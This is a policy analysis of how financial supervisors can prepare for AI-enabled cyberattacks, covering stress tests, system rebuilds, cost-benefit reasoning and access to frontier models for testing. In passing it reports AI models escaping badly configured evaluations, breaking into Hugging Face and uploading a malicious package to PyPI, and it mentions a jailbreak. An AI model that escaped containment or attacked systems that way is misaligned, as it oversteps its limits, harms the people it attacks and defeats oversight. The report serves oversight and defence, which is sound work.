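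This design is still useful. The scenario began after the break-in, so the attacker's skill and tools hardly mattered. But each bank worked on the damage to its own systems, so the exercise could not show whether all the banks would recover if they needed the same supplier's help in the same week.

The UK's tests assess the system as a whole more directly. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, they are exploratory, and the Bank invites systemically important firms to take part voluntarily and in rotation. The 2022 test involved corrupted data in a retail payment scheme. It showed that banks should plan ways to soften the effects of a failure, such as giving customers credit, as well as other ways to deliver payments. After the test, the FPC revised its impact tolerance for payments and settlement.

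The 2024 test examined services that financial firms provide to each other. One lesson was that a bank that suspects an infection can stop safe payments if it cuts its links to shared infrastructure indiscriminately. Firms therefore need to decide in advance which links to keep open, and under what conditions.

The Bank plans to test a scenario involving frontier AI in 2027. According to Business Quarter, the test will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond and restore services. The Bank launched its current test, on the failure of a cloud provider, in April 2026 and will publish the findings in summer 2027. If the next test also takes about 15 months from launch to findings, the horizon will grow about ninefold in that time, assuming it doubles every 4.7 months.

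A scenario based on the best model of spring 2027 would therefore be out of date before most firms could learn from it. The Bank could avoid much of this problem by specifying the damage, such as which services are down, at how many firms and for how long, while leaving the model that caused it vague.

The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that CBEST's simulated attacks are based on present threats, although the Bank is now updating the scheme as attackers' abilities change. A CBEST exercise gives a bank a list of weaknesses to fix now, whereas a stress test can examine an attack that nobody can yet carry out.

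Authorities also need practice. In his August letter to the G20, Bailey asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin reports. The Bank scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. Specialists can all help the victim of a single incident, but when there are several, someone has to decide who gets help first.

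The G7's finance ministers approved similar exercises in October, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). These are tabletop drills, in which participants talk through their decisions without touching live systems. They are cheap enough to repeat after an important model release, but they can't show whether a backup will load.

Rehearsals can show people that they are less ready than they thought. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) reports that firms' plans failed in a simulated attack on cables and satellites. The exercise was not about AI, but a bank that loses its communications faces much the same problem whatever the cause.

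### Rebuilding a bank's systems from bare hardware

In July the Bank of England raised two ways to strengthen recovery, a "bare metal rebuild" and a stand-in facility. Neither is a general requirement yet.

A bare metal rebuild starts with computers that have no software, not even an operating system. In an environment isolated from the intruder, staff reinstall the operating system, the accounts that control access, the bank's applications and finally its data. Ordinary restoration from backup is faster, but the intruder may have altered the backups or left a hidden way back in. A full rebuild removes most places where an intruder could hide, provided the bank has kept clean copies of everything it needs.

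The bank cannot easily guarantee that its backup copies are clean. If the intruder got in three months ago, as in the ESRB's espionage scenario, any program saved since then is suspect, but restoring account data from that date would lose all the payments made since. The bank therefore has to store programs and data separately and check the data against other records, such as those of the banks it trades with. The chapter on trusted recovery in *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, includes completing unfinished work and reconciling the results. The bank must also patch or shield the flaw that let the attacker in, or the same attack will work again.

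All this could take days. In the meantime, a stand-in facility, which is a separate, simpler system, can provide a minimum level of service. Card networks already do something similar on a small scale. When a bank's computers don't respond, the network can approve customers' purchases within limits the bank has set. Suppose a rebuild takes five days and the bank's tolerance for an outage in urgent payments is 24 hours. Without a stand-in, the bank exceeds the tolerance by four days. If a stand-in can take over urgent payments within six hours, the bank stays within the tolerance, even though most of its other services are still down.

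The backup system needs to differ enough from the main system to survive an attack that disables it. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing and the causes are unrelated, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000, but if they run the same flawed software, that may rise to 1 in 100. Using different software reduces this risk, but the bank then has a second set of programs to maintain and patch.

These measures help whatever tool the attacker used, because they start from a system that is already broken or untrustworthy. They would also help after a fire, sabotage by an employee or a faulty update. But they can't recover stolen secrets, and they don't help against an intruder nobody has noticed.

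### When preparation is worth the cost

A simple way to decide whether to prepare for a threat is to compare the cost of preparing with the average loss from not preparing. Suppose that preparing costs a bank 1 and being unprepared when the threat arrives costs it 20. If the threat arrives with probability p, a bank that doesn't prepare loses 20p on average. Preparing is therefore cheaper when p is greater than 5 percent.

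A supervisor can be right to demand preparation for a threat it thinks unlikely. If preparing costs 1 unit of money and would prevent a loss of 20 units, and the threat has a 10 percent chance of occurring, the spending will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. But the average loss it prevents is 2 units, twice its cost.

Real measures usually prevent only part of the loss, and some bring benefits even if the threat never comes. If a measure costs C, prevents a share e of the loss L, and brings a benefit B in any case, it is worth buying when

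p > (C − B) / (e × L)

If it prevents only half the loss of 20, the threshold rises from 5 to 10 percent. If it also saves 0.6 by shortening ordinary outages, the threshold falls to 4 percent.

Banks and supervisors can apply this rule correctly and still disagree, because much of the damage from a systemic incident falls on people outside the bank. If the bank would bear only 4 of the 20, preparing is worth the money to the bank only when the chance exceeds 25 percent. When the chance is between 5 and 25 percent, preparing is worth the money for society as a whole but not for the bank. This is a good argument for letting supervisors make some of these decisions.

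The weakest part of the rule is its estimate of the loss. No cyberattack has brought down a modern financial system, so there is no record to base the estimate on. If the true loss is 5, the threshold is 20 percent, and if it is 100, the threshold is 1 percent. A supervisor who thinks these two losses equally likely would use the average, 52.5, and get a threshold just under 2 percent, which depends almost entirely on the larger guess.

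Critics can fairly object that such a rule could justify almost any burden. With an imagined loss of 1,000, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to justify a measure, and nobody has the evidence to distinguish that from one in ten thousand. The rule is also applied to each measure separately, so twenty measures might all pass and together cost more than a bank can pay. The ESRB itself warns that constantly rising security budgets could take money from banks' main business and leave them weaker.

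Comparing measures with each other is a partial remedy. Suppose two measures each cost 1. The first has a 6 percent chance of preventing a loss of 20, and the second has a 30 percent chance of preventing a loss of 10. The average loss prevented is 1.2 for the first and 3 for the second, so a bank that can afford only one should choose the second, even though it addresses a smaller loss.

### Should supervisors plan on the trend?

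Much of the dispute about probabilities concerns whether AI will keep improving at its recent pace. Those who expect a slowdown often argue that developers can't go on increasing computing power so quickly, because chips, electricity and money are limited. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained several leading models with relatively little computing power weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, since improvements in algorithms may also become harder to find.

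Others have given reasons to expect faster progress. In July the Bank of England cited evidence that developers already use AI to speed up parts of AI research, mainly coding and evaluation, though it considered fully autonomous self-improvement unproven. The ESRB points out that models trained specifically to find flaws might be even better at it than the spring models, whose hacking skill was a by-product. According to the Bank, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that these capabilities were developing over months, not years. The "Zero Energy" results have since supported that warning.

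A slowdown would postpone many threats without preventing them. Suppose an attack becomes practical once the horizon reaches ten times its current length. At 4.7 months per doubling, that takes about 16 months, so a bank that starts a two-year rebuild now finishes eight months too late. If the doubling time slows to 12 months, the attack becomes practical after 40 months and the bank finishes 16 months early. Finishing early has drawbacks, since the bank could have invested the money elsewhere and the new system will have aged, but they are smaller than those of finishing late. Even if the best models stopped improving, open-weight models would probably keep catching up for some months and bring existing capabilities to more attackers.

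The best-known argument against long-term alarm is that defenders will benefit more than attackers as models improve. The ESRB agrees about the long term but thinks attackers have a "decisive" advantage in the meantime. Software makers could, for example, use the models to remove flaws before they release a product, which would protect every customer at once.

The ESRB gives no date for this change, and its main reason for expecting it is that defenders gained more than attackers from earlier technologies. It also describes obstacles that could delay the change, such as old systems designed with little thought for security and open-source projects that can't issue fixes fast enough. EU banks also can't count on access to the best defensive models. But if the ESRB is right about both periods, supervisors should prepare for several dangerous years and be wary of making every emergency measure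 permanent.

### Limiting the cost of a wrong guess

Supervisors can avoid some of the dispute by starting with measures that are worth having whether or not AI keeps improving. In the formula above, their ordinary benefit B is at least as large as their cost C. An accurate list of a bank's systems, software and suppliers is probably one such measure. It helps staff find what to patch, notice connections that shouldn't exist, and decide what to rebuild first, so it is useful in all three of the ESRB's scenarios. The Bank of England calls such mapping an immediate priority, partly because banks also need it to prepare for quantum computers.

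Recovery measures come close to meeting this test because ordinary outages are common, but an expensive stand-in facility may not pay for itself without a serious threat. Supervisors can ask banks to carry out costlier measures in stages. Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of arriving and full preparation costs 1. A bank could spend 0.2 now on designs, contracts and clean copies of software, and the remaining 0.8 only if the threat starts to appear. If the warning is reliable, the average cost is 0.28.

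A bank that stages the work may finish too late. If the chance of this is q when the threat arrives, it adds 2q to the average cost, since 10 percent of 20 is 2. Staging is then cheaper than doing everything immediately as long as q is below 36 percent. A bank that could finish the remaining work in a month would probably meet that condition, but one that still needed 18 months and could expect only a few months' warning would not. Staging therefore works best if the bank spends the early money on the work that takes longest.

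The FPC similarly advises firms to begin planning for quantum computing now, because the work has to fit investment cycles that last several years, but to remain able to speed up if the technology advances faster than expected. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for European authorities to accept "quick and dirty" answers to AI cyber risk, and for action on poor patching by large technology companies. A rough measure is easier to justify if it is cheap and the supervisor can withdraw it later.

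Supervisors can also commit to relaxing requirements if progress slows. The countercyclical capital buffer is a precedent. The FPC cut it to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020 and has since restored it to 2 percent. Cyber measures are harder to reverse, so a promise to relax them mostly limits running costs. A supervisor can ask for fewer tests or allow a bank to reduce its overnight patching team, but it can't return the money spent on a stand-in facility.

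Keeping the promise may be difficult. The public is likely to blame supervisors for attacks they failed to prepare for, but hardly anyone will notice an unnecessary precaution. A year without serious attacks wouldn't show that the precautions are unnecessary, because they may have prevented the attacks. It would be better to name in advance the evidence that would justify withdrawing a measure, such as 12 months without improvement on tests that the best models still fail, together with no increase in successful attacks after open-weight models catch up. The ESRB has promised quarterly reassessments without setting any such conditions.

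## What supervisors can see of the frontier

A supervisor that promises to withdraw a measure once test results stop improving can keep that promise only if someone tests the newest models and shares the results. Financial supervisors rarely run such tests themselves. In October 2025 the FSB told the G20 that authorities were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI's risks to finance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Limited data made cyber risk and dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor.

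Supervisors get most of their information from five sources.

| Source | What a supervisor can learn | Who controls it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | What a model can do under set conditions | The developer, who decides whether to submit the model | Withheld models and later versions |
| Developers' own reports | Test results, safeguards and some failures | The developer | Whatever the developer leaves out |
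| Controlled access (Glasswing, Daybreak) | What a model finds in real software | The developer and its home government | Access can end overnight |
| Firms' incident reports | Which attacks caused serious disruption | Firms, under legal duties | They arrive after the damage, and the victim may not know what tools the attacker used |
| Supplier registers | Which companies a firm buys technology from | Firms, under DORA | Suppliers' own suppliers, and open-source code |

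### Testing by consent

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so developers can decline to give it access. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until after launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that similar US organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain the decision, and UK officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

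Testing the public version of a model is a poor substitute for testing the restricted one. In its release report, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 as the same model, except that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Tests of Fable 5.1 alone therefore partly measure its safeguards, and could understate what an approved partner can do with Mythos 5.1, or what a criminal could do with that partner's account.

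A model's name also doesn't show which version was tested. A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI found that a newer version beat the one it had tested first (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A supervisor who reads a score therefore needs to know the version, the safeguards and the token budget.

The strongest models may have no release date. Anthropic has several that it has not released, and the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a public authority gets it three months after that. The authority is then testing a model that the company began using six months earlier. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months inside the company too, the company's newest model can by then handle tasks 2.4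 times as long as those the authority's model can handle.

Publication adds another delay, which was 89 days for GPT-6 Astra's "Zero Energy" results. The Bank of England may have learned of them sooner through its work with AISI, but a central bank without such a relationship probably had to wait for publication. Confidential sharing would shorten this delay with few drawbacks, but a supervisor that learns something in confidence can't easily explain to banks why they should suddenly hurry.

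Developers' own reports can be quicker and are sometimes surprisingly candid. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Supervisors should take such reports seriously, but only the company knows what else it could have disclosed.

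### Glasswing, Daybreak and the export ban

Controlled access can show what a model finds in the software that banks actually run, which a test score can't. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and later grew to about 200. Participants could use Anthropic's model only for defence (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*). OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak.

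European authorities wanted the findings as well as the model. According to The Next Web, the European Central Bank, euro-area finance ministers and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks use every day. No European institution could see what those flaws were. Developers have good reason to be careful with such findings, because attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws.

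In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. That month, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with Parliament and ENISA, citing short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had since agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree how ENISA would keep its access secure (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

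The US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the government cited a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The directive barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic blocked both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic withdraws top AI models after US security objections*.

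The ESRB's July note described access as suspended for all customers, but some early participants, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). ENISA did not keep access. The Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

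By 27 June Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026)), and the US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, Mythos 5 went back only to approved US organisations, so the end of the ban changed little for EU authorities.

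On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, 156 days after the Mythos announcement. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon roughly doubles over that period. ENISA got the model nine days after Anthropic had launched its successor, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive. OpenAI gave ENISA access much sooner. The agency already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release.

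Access has therefore improved since the ESRB's warning, but ENISA is not a financial supervisor, so banks and the ECB benefit only if it passes on what it learns. The Commission also has not said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, or whether legal pressure helped to secure it. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on models that pose systemic risk, and it had said it would seek access if necessary. If Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, it could refuse a future request.

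Even a firm legal right might fail under another export ban, because the developer would face conflicting orders from two governments. The ESRB compares such controls to earlier restrictions on encryption and warns that unequal access could become permanent.

### Incidents and hidden suppliers

Incident reports show what models do in real use, which supervisors cannot learn from tests or controlled access. Under DORA, an EU firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it. That is fast enough to warn other banks about an attack still under way.

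The reports are less useful for following AI capabilities. Suppose attackers use AI in 40 serious attacks on banks in one quarter, and the banks recognise this in ten of them. If they recognise it in 20 attacks the next quarter, AI-assisted attacks may have doubled, or banks may have become better at spotting the use of AI. Supervisors also don't hear about attacks that failed without causing disruption, though a rise in failed attempts could be an early sign that attackers have new tools.

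Financial supervisors may not hear about an accident at an AI company. The break-in at Hugging Face did not disrupt a bank, so no bank had anything to report, but it was highly relevant to judging how well developers contain their models.

DORA's supplier registers help show how far an incident could spread. In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities used them to designate 19 critical technology suppliers. But the ESRB points out that some financial firms are exempt from keeping a register, so the registers don't cover the whole system.

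A register that records only direct suppliers can make a concentrated system look diverse. Suppose thirty banks buy payment software from ten small companies, with three banks using each. According to the register, the failure of any one company affects three banks. But if all ten companies rent space in the same data centre, its failure stops all thirty banks, and the register would not show that shared dependence.

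AI models are becoming one of these dependencies. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days in June. A bank that relied on it to check its code would have lost a defence without any cyberattack. So would a bank whose security supplier used the model, and that bank might not have known that it depended on Anthropic. The ESRB says that firms need a clear understanding of where they and their suppliers use AI. Until firms have this information, a supervisor can't compile it for the whole system.

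### Proposals for a better view

Among financial officials, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has pressed hardest for better testing of frontier models. In July he wrote in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026) that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing these models before wider deployment, since no country could "seal itself off" from the risks.

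At the end of August Bailey repeated the argument in a letter to the G20 as chair of the FSB. He warned that many countries lack protocols for controlling how companies develop, release and deploy their most capable models (The National, 2026). Covering development matters because tests just before release come too late to prevent a model from escaping during training or evaluation. A useful protocol would have to specify who tests a model, which version they get, how long they have, who sees the results and what result would delay the release.

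In its letter, the Financial Stability Board (2026) promised only to look at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". It can't order AI companies to submit to tests, and neither can most of the finance ministries and central banks among its members. The letter was therefore mainly a request to governments.

*Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) reports that in September Bailey put testing ahead of regulation. This order makes sense if nobody yet knows what a rule should require. But the Mythos 5.1 episode, earlier that month, showed that testing is limited when testers have no legal right to it. A law that only gives testers access could come before any broader regulation.

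In a lecture in Zurich on 9 November, Bailey added incidents to the list, asking for better reporting, monitoring and investigation of them, and for more extensive tests before and after release. Testing might also show that people need more ways to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*. Investigation is probably the most valuable addition, because a supervisor learns little from a report that a model escaped unless someone independent finds out why and whether other companies' models could do the same.

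According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA are also drafting a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The G7's planned exercises can show whether authorities would share information in a crisis, but not what the next model can do.

The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

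An auditor can check whether a company secured a model, tested it as promised and acted on the results. Such checks could make developers' own reports more trustworthy and might have caught the badly configured evaluations. But the commitments are voluntary, and checking a company's controls doesn't measure how well its models can hack. Financial supervisors would also need to see the auditors' findings, or at least a summary.

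### Does wider access spread the danger?

Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic has repeatedly cited potential misuse as its reason for limiting access to Mythos. Each new participant adds employees who might misuse the model and accounts that an attacker might take over.

Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1 percent chance a year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. With 40 organisations, the chance that at least one lets an attacker in is about 4 percent, and with 200 it is 18 percent. Adding one public testing body to the 200 increases that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Adding 24, one for each country or jurisdiction with authorities in the FSB, raises it to about 20 percent.

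On these invented numbers, the danger is a much stronger reason to exclude hundreds more companies than to exclude ENISA or AISI. A public body could be an unusually attractive target, especially if it collected results on every company's models. But most supervisors need only the test results, which they can read without an account that lets them run the model.

### Who should judge the tests?

Supervisors may come to depend for information on the AI companies whose products create the risk. In May, Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on the flaws Mythos had found, after a request from Bailey, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. The briefing was better than nothing, but the company chose what to present, and its audience had few ways to check it. A developer might exaggerate a danger to advertise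 a model's power or play it down to avoid regulation.

A public tester that needs a developer's consent has a milder form of the same problem, because annoying the developer could lose it access to the next model. A legal right to test would help, as would having several developers to compare. OpenAI's quick cooperation with ENISA, for example, made Anthropic's delay harder to defend. Some banks are already looking for alternatives. BNP Paribas has expanded its partnership with the French AI company Mistral, though a bank that switches suppliers still depends on an AI company.

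Lack of staff is a more practical objection. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, began that work with 36 people, according to The Next Web. Bank supervisors who tried to build their own testing teams would compete with it and with AI companies for the same few specialists. The supervisors would probably produce worse tests than AISI, which spent five months building "Zero Energy" with outside help.

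Most financial supervisors are therefore better off relying on a specialist body, and in November the FPC judged testing by such bodies important. But AISI cannot determine how long payments would be down if a model like GPT-6.2 Astra attacked a shared supplier, or whether banks could cope. Supervisors need a few people who understand both the tests and banking well enough to ask whether anyone was defending the test network and to judge what the answer means for a payment system.

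Supervisors who relied on a single specialist body would be exposed if a developer withheld a model from it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Two or three bodies in different countries that shared results would be safer, and would need far fewer accounts than a separate tester in every country. These bodies would still need the cooperation of the US government, whose June order stopped foreigners from using two leading models.
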